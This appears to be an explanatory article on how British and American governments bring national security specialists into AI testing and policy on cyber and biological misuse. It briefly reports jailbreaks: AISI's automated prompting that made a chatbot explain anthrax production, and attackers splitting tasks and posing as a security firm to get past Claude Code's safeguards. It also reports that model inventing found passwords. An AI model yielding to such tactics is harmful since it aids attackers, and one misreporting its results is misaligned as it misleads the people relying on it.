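# Government use of national security expertise in AI policy on cyber and biological misuse

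## What the practice is, and the terms it uses

In September 2023 the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government unit that studied the risks of the most advanced AI systems, announced an advisory board with both AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and security officials. The officials included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it brought in security expertise because some risks from advanced AI "touch areas of national security". AI systems could add to cyber threats as they approach human skill at writing software, and to biological threats as they get better at modelling biology.

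The British and American governments now regularly bring national security specialists into AI policy because they worry that AI will help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. These specialists' expertise comes from intelligence, defence, cyber defence, weapons or biosecurity work, either inside government or on contract to it.

Some of these specialists only advise, as Keast-Butler and her colleagues did, while others help design tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Taskforce, recently built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether AI models (the trained programs behind products such as chatbots) could break into it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that handles cyber defence, helped review the network's security, and an American security company, SpecterOps, helped build it, according to Help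 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Specialists also run tests themselves as AISI staff. The institute recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

In the United States, a security official also decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives this decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Britain has no equivalent role. AISI's findings may influence ministers and companies, but the institute has no regulatory power.

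### The basic terms

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Harm that a system causes without anyone intending it is not misuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions headlines about terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons and about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacking governments. The terrorists' attempts are clearly misuse, but an agent breaking into a government network is misuse only if somebody meant it to.

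A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and which step stops most people who try. For example, if most burglars try the door and leave when they find it locked, a good lock prevents more burglaries than a safe. AI testers can use the same reasoning to decide what to test. If most would-be hackers fail because they cannot find a weakness in the software they want to attack, an AI model that finds weaknesses would help them far more than one that explains in general terms what hacking is.

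A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. It is like the practical part of a driving test, in which the examiner watches the candidate drive. For example, AISI has had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which The New York Times said would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the best alternative, such as an internet search. If a home cook bakes the same loaf from a chatbot's recipe as from a library book, the chatbot has provided no uplift. In April 2026, two British ministers described the effect without using the word in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals,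 and that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise.

Uplift and capability are easy to confuse, but they need different experiments. To measure uplift, a tester has to compare people who have the model with people who do not. In Zero Energy, the models worked alone, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security pointed out. A model that scores badly on its own might still be very useful to a competent criminal, and one that scores well might add little to what an expert could already do.

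Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that check what the user types and what the model sends back. The model may still contain harmful knowledge, but users cannot easily get it.

To find out what a model can do, testers switch its safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. To find out how well the safeguards work, a red team leaves them on and tries to get round them, playing the attacker so that the defender can find and repair the gaps. The New York Times described four AISI experts asking a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. Anyone reading a test result needs to know whether the safeguards were on, because a model that proves dangerous without them may still be hard for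 an ordinary user to exploit if they work well.

Testing before release means a developer lets outside testers use a model before the public can. Like crash-testing a car before it goes on sale, this can catch problems before they hurt anyone. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

Unlike car makers, which must meet safety standards by law, AI companies mostly give access because they choose to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that AISI has no legal power to make companies share a model and relies on their goodwill. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among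 the companies that have signed them.

Classified information is information that a government restricts because its disclosure could damage national security. Governments sort it into levels, and the highest standard level is top secret. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after a background check, that a person may see information up to a certain level. The holder also needs a job-related reason to see any particular document.

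These rules affect who can run which tests. CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to its official page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses it. The page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the centre's newest name. The NSA is helping to develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for models' cyber capabilities. An AI researcher without clearance could not read or criticise those tasks.

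### Why governments group cyber and biology, and how the two differ

Official statements regularly name hacking and biological weapons together, usually with chemical weapons. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the British defence trade association ADS. The official description of CAISI's work also lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons together.

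Governments use national security expertise in this area partly because the harm can be severe. A cyber attack can shut down a hospital or a power supply, and a contagious pathogen can kill people far from where it was released.

Both fields are also dual use: the same knowledge serves helpful and harmful ends. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the thieves who exploit them, and a model that understands viruses helps people develop vaccines. If a developer made a model useless for every question on these subjects, defenders would lose its help too. Somebody has to judge which kinds of help bring a person close to a weapon, which is hard without knowing how people make and use weapons.

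Governments hold much of that knowledge. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, says the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. It also points to the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Britain, AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation. Private companies also have such knowledge, particularly in cyber defence, where firms such as SpecterOps do a great deal of the work.

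The two fields have little in common in how they test, though. Cyber specialists can rehearse an entire attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a break-in harms nobody. On one such range, Zero Energy, the models began with a computer connected to the network but no login details for the company's Windows systems, and they had to gain administrative control of the part that held its research. After a run, the testers could check whether a model had obtained the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, and they could repeat the test as often as they liked. The models had to carry out the attack from beginning to end, but a range is still a simplification. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that this one had no human defenders and took five months to design and build.

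Real cyber attacks also happen every day, so specialists can compare their tests with what criminals and foreign states are doing. The Jakarta Post mentioned recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. When attackers change their methods, defenders see the change in the incidents they investigate, and testers can revise the range.

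Testers can't do anything comparable in biology, because nobody can responsibly make and release a dangerous pathogen to find out whether an AI model's advice was any good. Instead, they have to break the path to a weapon into parts and examine those they can safely study, for instance by questioning the model or watching people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with its help. They must then estimate what success at those parts would mean for the whole path. They have few real events to check the estimate against, because biological attacks are so rare that people still discuss the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Assessments therefore rely more on expert judgement in biology than in cyber, and that judgement is harder to prove wrong.

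The difference in visible evidence has also affected which American agencies lead. Horizon says the current agencies lead because advanced models transformed the cyber field specifically. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a similar change in biology soon, but many others are sceptical. If he is right, offices with experience of biological incidents would probably take a larger role.

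### The main bodies

The table lists the most important organisations in Britain and the United States. Several other countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore, have institutes similar to AISI.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK Cabinet Office | Tests leading AI models before and after release, and informs policymakers about their risks |
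| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK, within GCHQ | Advises organisations on cyber defence, and helps AISI with its cyber ranges |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; officially CAISSI since October 2026) | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Defense Department | Gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks; its director determines which models are covered frontier models |
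| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and gives security guidance to critical infrastructure |
| National laboratories | US Energy Department | Run supercomputers and, at the weapons laboratories, hold classified facilities and weapons expertise |

### A short chronology, 2023 to 2026

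The British government announced its AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States created its own institute. In 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. Executive Order 14409 followed in June. In July the British government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety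 accord on 29 September, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both. On 1 December AISI published its results from Zero Energy.

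## What security specialists know that AI developers do not

The case for bringing national security specialists into AI testing is that they know who intends harm and what those people lack, know which step in an attack defeats most people who try, and know facts that governments keep secret. Developers understand their own models better than any official does, but someone who knows only the model cannot tell whether its newest skill would make a difference to a real attacker.

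### Who intends harm, and what they lack

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so a model that is useless to one may be valuable to another. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) sorted attackers by what they could do with AI. The agency judged that only the most capable states had the money, training data and expertise to use AI fully in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt models that anyone can buy or download. Skilled criminals would look for ways round the safeguards on those models and sell AI hacking tools "as a service" to novices, activists and hackers for hire.

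Testers need to ask a different question about each type of attacker. For novices, they need to know whether the model's help is enough to finish an attack. For skilled criminals, it matters more how long the safeguards hold against someone good at breaking them. Safeguards on a commercial model do nothing against a state that trains its own, so in that case the results mainly help defenders decide which weaknesses to repair first.

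Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in a June 2026 lecture that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's cyber attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water (Computer Weekly, 2026). An AI developer could not have produced that figure, because its staff see an account, a payment method and a stream of requests. An intelligence agency can compare an intruder's tools and servers with those of groups it has followed for years. The figure doesn't show where AI makes the most difference, however, because states were breaking into infrastructure long before chatbots existed and less capable attackers may gain more from AI.

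Specialists also know most about the groups they already watch. In the case of the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had helped investigators examine the evidence. He died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked among the experts for years without anyone stopping him. Intelligence agencies do best against groups that have members, messages and a history. Someone acting alone for the first time has none of these, and many people concerned about AI and biology worry about that kind of attacker.

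### Which step defeats most attempts

A simple calculation shows why bottlenecks matter. The numbers here are invented for illustration and describe no real attack.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker must succeed at every one. The chances of success are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. If success at one step does not change the odds at the next, the attacker's overall chance is the product of all five, or 1.8%. Out of 1,000 people who try, about 900 get past the first step but only about 18 finish. Step three is the bottleneck, because nine out of ten people who reach it fail.

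Now suppose an AI model helps with just one step.

| Illustrative case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Overall success | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 1 |
| AI helps with step two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.8 times |
| AI helps with step three | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.2% | 4 times |

The model's help with step three is far more dangerous than its help with step two, even though it raises the probability of success by 30 percentage points at step three and 40 at step two. Each improvement multiplies the attacker's overall chance of success by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 1.8 for step two (0.9 divided by 0.5) and 4 for step three (0.4 divided by 0.1). Perfect help with step two would only double the overall chance, while perfect help with step three would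 multiply it by ten.

A tester who does not know which step limits attackers will therefore measure the wrong thing. They might judge a model dangerous because it excels at step two, or clear a model because it is poor at step four, where most attackers needed no help.

Real attacks are more complicated than this. An attacker who can try step three ten times, with the same odds each time, has about a 65% chance of completing it. That raises the overall chance of success from 1.8% to almost 12% without any improvement in skill. Retrying is often cheap in cyber attacks. For one of the models that broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, a typical successful run cost $168, according to Help Net Security. In biology, a failed attempt can waste weeks of work.

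Attackers may also find a way around the bottleneck. The designers of Zero Energy intended the models to break into outward-facing computers before reaching the protected services inside, but a misconfigured router let the models skip that stage. Specialists can describe the path human attackers usually take, but they can't be sure an AI model will take it too.

### What changes when more people try

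The example so far includes only each person's chance of success. AI may also lead more people to try, because a task that once looked hopeless begins to look possible.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt the illustrative attack. At a 1.8% success rate, slightly fewer than two succeed. With AI help at step three, about seven do. If the same model also leads 400 equally able newcomers to try, the expected number of successes rises to 36, which is 20 times the original. Newcomers would probably be less skilled than people who were willing to try without help. If they succeeded half as often, the total would be about 22, still 12 times the original.

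An uplift experiment can measure the fourfold rise in each person's chances of success, but not the fivefold rise in attempts, because the researchers recruited the participants and told them to try. Estimating how many people would want to try requires studying real groups and what has discouraged them so far. Mistakes about the number of attackers affect the calculation just as much as mistakes about the model.

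### What the evidence says about real bottlenecks

The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that the most significant development in cyber would "highly likely" come from AI that helps people find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. It added that attackers already needed only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this time.

ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that 88% of the incidents the NCSC studied at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways: attackers exploited internet-facing applications, sent deceptive messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote-access services. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), an article from the British technology trade body techUK, notes that even state-linked intruders often used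 flaws that already had a fix. A test of whether a model can discover an entirely new flaw may therefore measure a skill that many attackers don't need. A model that could quickly find thousands of unpatched machines might help them more.

These records are limited as evidence about bottlenecks because they come mostly from attackers who got far enough to be noticed. Attempts that failed early are rarely reported. Intelligence agencies may learn about some of them from intercepted messages or informants, which is one reason they could add information that incident statistics lack.

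In biology, the best-known candidate for the bottleneck is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, made the fullest case for its importance in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former weapons scientists and compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with the efforts of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

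She argued that access to materials and written information was rarely what held biological weapons programmes back. They needed experienced people who worked together for years and told each other what went wrong. Managers kept teams apart for secrecy, which made this harder. Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained scientists but failed to make a working biological weapon.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientific knowledge bears on security policy, reached a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012). One of her cases was a 2002 experiment in which American researchers built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Many commentators took this as proof that almost anyone could soon do the same. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that they had relied on skills their laboratory had developed over many years, which their published article did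 not convey.

If tacit knowledge is the bottleneck, a model that gives excellent written answers about biology improves step two in the example but not step three. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, challenged this reassuring view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argued that people can put much more laboratory skill into words than the theory allows, so a model can coach a beginner through it. The histories cannot settle the question because nobody in them had a tutor that could answer follow-up questions at any hour. Laboratory uplift trials can test it more directly.

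Neither Ben Ouagrham-Gormley nor Vogel needed secret reports for her main argument. The people who knew where the weapons programmes struggled were the scientists who had worked in them. A government that wants to find the bottleneck in biology should recruit people with laboratory experience, because an intelligence officer who has followed weapons programmes only on paper may know less about it than a working virologist.

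### Facts that are secret

The claim about secret facts is the hardest for outsiders to test. Their fairest check is to read what governments publish based on such facts. When the NCSC released its May 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported.

That document gave judgements with very little of the evidence behind them. The analysts named no attacker and described no operation, but they stated how sure they were, using a scale that British intelligence analysts share. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. For example, they saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up.

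The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the latest in the series, looks ahead to 2028. Like the earlier assessment, it combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The NCSC published it on 3 November alongside its annual review. In the review, the agency judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malicious software in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The agency also expected states including Russia and China to use AI routinely in their cyber operations.

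In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. techUK reported that none of the AI use the agency had seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. An AI developer could not easily have known this, because it depends on seeing inside many victims' networks. The finding is useful to policymakers, who might otherwise spend money preparing for new kinds of attack while old software goes unpatched.

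The June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) contains much less information. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the partners' cyber security agencies jointly said that they expected advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but cited no cases, named no attackers and gave no probabilities. They advised installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access and rehearsing for incidents, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

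The public mainly learns from the warning that five governments with access to secret reporting agree the matter is urgent. That may persuade a company director to stop putting off an expensive upgrade. But researchers have almost nothing to check, because the signatories did not say what event, by what date, would show they were wrong.

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to check, and so far the results are mixed. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. Its 2025 review reported 204 "nationally significant" incidents, up from 89 the year before. The count then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, but more than half of that year came after the forecast period. The rise fits the forecast but does not prove that AI caused it, because the counts depend on what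 victims report and how the agency classifies it, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. Despite the fall, Horne warned in November 2026 of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented increase.

The 2025 analysts also thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, though they wrote that "technical surprise is likely". By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy without human help. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading this as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The simulated break-in makes the analysts' forecast look less safe, but does not refute it, because the forecast was about real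 attacks.

The most useful secrets probably never appear in a public document. An example is which software a hostile state has learned to break. Testers with clearance can use such facts, under strict handling rules, to decide what to test. AI companies can hire former officials who understand attackers and bottlenecks, and the large ones do, but these people lose access to current intelligence when they leave the job that required it. Secret facts are therefore the part of the government's advantage that companies would find hardest to copy and that the public has to take most on trust.

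### The objection that developers see misuse first

An AI company can watch people use its models, which governments normally can't. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an operation its staff had detected two months earlier. The company said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The intruders succeeded in a small number of cases.

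Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work and that people had made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group got round the model's safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. According to the report, the model sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

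No published government assessment had described so specifically how an attacker used AI, or at which step the AI failed. On this evidence, the company knew more about the bottleneck than the specialists did, at least for its own product. The case also complicates the division of attackers into states that build their own models and everyone else, since a state-backed group apparently found a commercial model good enough.

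But Anthropic could see only what happened on its own systems. Developers have no record of someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately, and each sees only a fragment when someone divides the work between several companies. They can also learn little from their logs about what happens afterwards in the victim's network, or who is behind an account. Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it published little of the technical evidence that outside researchers would need to check this, and several of them complained. An intelligence agency that already tracked the group could have confirmed or corrected the judgement.

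A company's logs also reveal misuse only after attackers have the model, while testing before release is meant to find the danger earlier. The objection is a good reason for companies to share what they see with governments promptly, but a weak reason to leave governments out, because each side knows things the other does not.

### The record on biological weapons

The second main objection is harder to answer. AI testers may be wrong to defer to intelligence agencies, which have seriously overestimated some biological weapons threats and seriously underestimated others.

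Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a secret programme in which tens of thousands of people worked, much of it hidden inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 60 people and made Western officials suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how little Western governments understood of the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

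American intelligence agencies then overestimated Iraq, judging in October 2002 that it had biological weapons and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion. In 2005 a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories had come from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American officials had not questioned him themselves before the war.

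The same commission found the opposite error in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's biological work was further along than the agencies had believed before 2001. So analysts cannot correct for past mistakes simply by assuming the worst or by assuming that the threat is exaggerated. Vogel, who also studied the Iraqi case, argued that analysts had concentrated on equipment and materials and paid too little attention to the bottleneck, which was whether people could make them work.

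Defenders of the specialists can reply that most of these mistakes concerned what a hidden programme was doing, whereas helping to design an AI test usually means judging which steps are difficult and what help would make them easier. Scientists can check many of those judgements in a laboratory without relying on a defector. The reply is weaker for estimates of how many people want to make a biological weapon and how close they are, which require much the same kind of judgement that failed in Iraq and Afghanistan.

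After Lord Butler's 2004 review of the British intelligence failures over Iraq, the British government also created a professional head of intelligence analysis to raise standards. That office now maintains the probability scale that the NCSC uses. A shared scale makes judgements clearer and mistakes easier to spot, but a bad source can still mislead analysts. On biological weapons, the Robb-Silberman commission advised intelligence agencies to work much more closely with outside biologists, who could tell them when a claim made no scientific sense.

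## How governments bring security specialists into AI bodies

A national security specialist who works on AI needs an employer, permission to read the relevant material and a boss who will listen. A biologist without these could not tell an intelligence agency that a claim makes no scientific sense. Governments have mainly used four arrangements to bring such specialists into AI bodies.

| Arrangement | Who employs the specialist | What the specialist can usually see | Whom the specialist answers to |
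|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on a board | Their own agency | That agency's secrets, plus what the AI body shows its board | The agency |
| Employee of a civilian institute | The institute | The institute's tests, plus secrets if they have clearance and an agency shares them | The institute's director and, above the director, a minister |
| Member of a panel of several agencies | Their own agency | That agency's secrets, plus the panel's shared work | The agency |
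| Contractor | A company, university or charity | Whatever the contract allows | Their employer, within the contract |

Advisers and panel members keep their access to current intelligence, but most have another full-time job. An institute's own staff can work on AI full time, but they depend on security agencies for classified information.

### Britain: security expertise around a civilian institute

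When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, the science department that housed it employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the taskforce claimed that its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them, and in October it put the figure at 150. These totals can make a team look more experienced than it is, because fifty people with one year each count the same as five people with ten. The government already employed plenty of security specialists but lacked AI researchers, so it hired the researchers and borrowed the security officials.

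The Taskforce's advisory board was one way to bring in security specialists without hiring them. Anne Keast-Butler continued to run GCHQ while she served on the board, and none of the security officials worked for Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the science secretary, and the science department's ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce. The intelligence agencies could advise the Taskforce but had no formal authority over it.

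The head of an intelligence agency can make introductions but is unlikely to write test questions, so the Taskforce turned to outside organisations for detailed work. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, agreed to study the overlap between AI and cyber security. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, would lead the work. By October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including some in biosecurity.

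The board continued after the Taskforce ended. In 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, listed Keast-Butler and the deputy national security adviser Matt Collins among its advisers, and employed more than 30 technical researchers.

The institute also works with security specialists lower down in government. In a February 2025 letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that the institute's scientists worked closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to assess what advanced AI could do in dual-use science (Kyle, 2025). They drew on the NCSC for cyber security. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team inside the institute to do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its first subjects was how abusers use AI to make sexual images of children,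 according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

Kyle gave no staff numbers and did not say what classified material the institute's researchers could read, so his letter does not show how extensive these links are. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy, the simulated company network, which is better evidence that its specialists do practical work for AISI.

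Kyle mentioned another partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The government launched it in November 2024 as a partnership between the intelligence agencies, companies and universities, including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. This lets agencies use academics' expertise without hiring them.

### Why ministers renamed the British institute

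Kyle announced the change in the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his letter, he argued that the new name better described the institute's work and matched what the public expected of it, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was handling elsewhere. Critics thought this focus too narrow. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were publicly available to download.

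How much changed is less clear. Kyle said in the government's announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, by then its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the immediate effect was a clearer public description and one new team. In his letter, Kyle even kept the possibility that AI models would cause harm without anyone directing them, a subject that had little to do with criminals or hostile states.

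The intelligence world gained a more direct role in AISI later in 2025, when Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director. His predecessor, Oliver Ilott, had come from the prime minister's private office. Transformer, which reported the appointment in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected it to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont presumably knows whom to ask for help at GCHQ, but as director of AISI he answers to ministers rather than to GCHQ.

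In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In its fact sheet, the UK government grouped this move with those of AI strategy and the drive to get civil servants to use AI. It justified all three moves by the need to speed up that drive, and did not mention national security as a reason. But the Cabinet Office has long housed the national security adviser's staff, so AISI is now closer to the officials who coordinate security policy. It still shares a department with people whose job is to spread the use of AI.

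### The United States: a panel of agencies

The US AI Safety Institute began inside NIST, a standards agency with no intelligence service or weapons laboratory. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI nevertheless gave the institute several security tasks. According to NIST, these included serving as the main government contact for companies on testing advanced models, and coordinating with other agencies on classified tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

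The institute needed those agencies' specialists, so in November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- The Defense Department took part through the NSA, which knows how foreign states hack, and through the office that leads the military's adoption of AI.
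- The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, whose resources include weapons scientists and supercomputers.
- The Department of Homeland Security included CISA, which defends civilian government networks.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, added knowledge of biology and medicine.

The members agreed to develop new tests together, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

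The TRAINS panel lets an NSA hacker and a laboratory chemist work on the same problem while keeping their jobs and their access to classified reports. But the institute does not control the other agencies' staff. If the NSA needs its best people for an urgent operation, the chair of TRAINS can object but can't keep them.

Outsiders also cannot tell from a list of agencies which experts take part. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who led a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). The laboratory described their work on AI but mentioned no work on weapons. They could consult colleagues who knew more about weapons, and the panel's value depends on whether they do.

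### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that his department complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But Lutnick kept the security work, and CAISI was to examine foreign AI systems and coordinate with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. TRAINS continued under CAISI and kept growing.

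The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this role more specific. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of advanced models for national security risks, working with AI developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also called for CAISI to look for hidden weaknesses in AI systems from rival countries, and to keep its tests up to date with help from national security agencies and research institutions. The plan called for agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but as a policy document it could not provide the money to pay them.

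CAISI can also call on people outside government. In May 2026 NIST relaunched a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. One of its six working groups covers chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST planned to admit new members with relevant skills "on a first-come, first-served basis". That fills a large group quickly, but it is a poor way to find the few people who know most about a particular weapon. FedScoop also noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to judge how useful the group has been.

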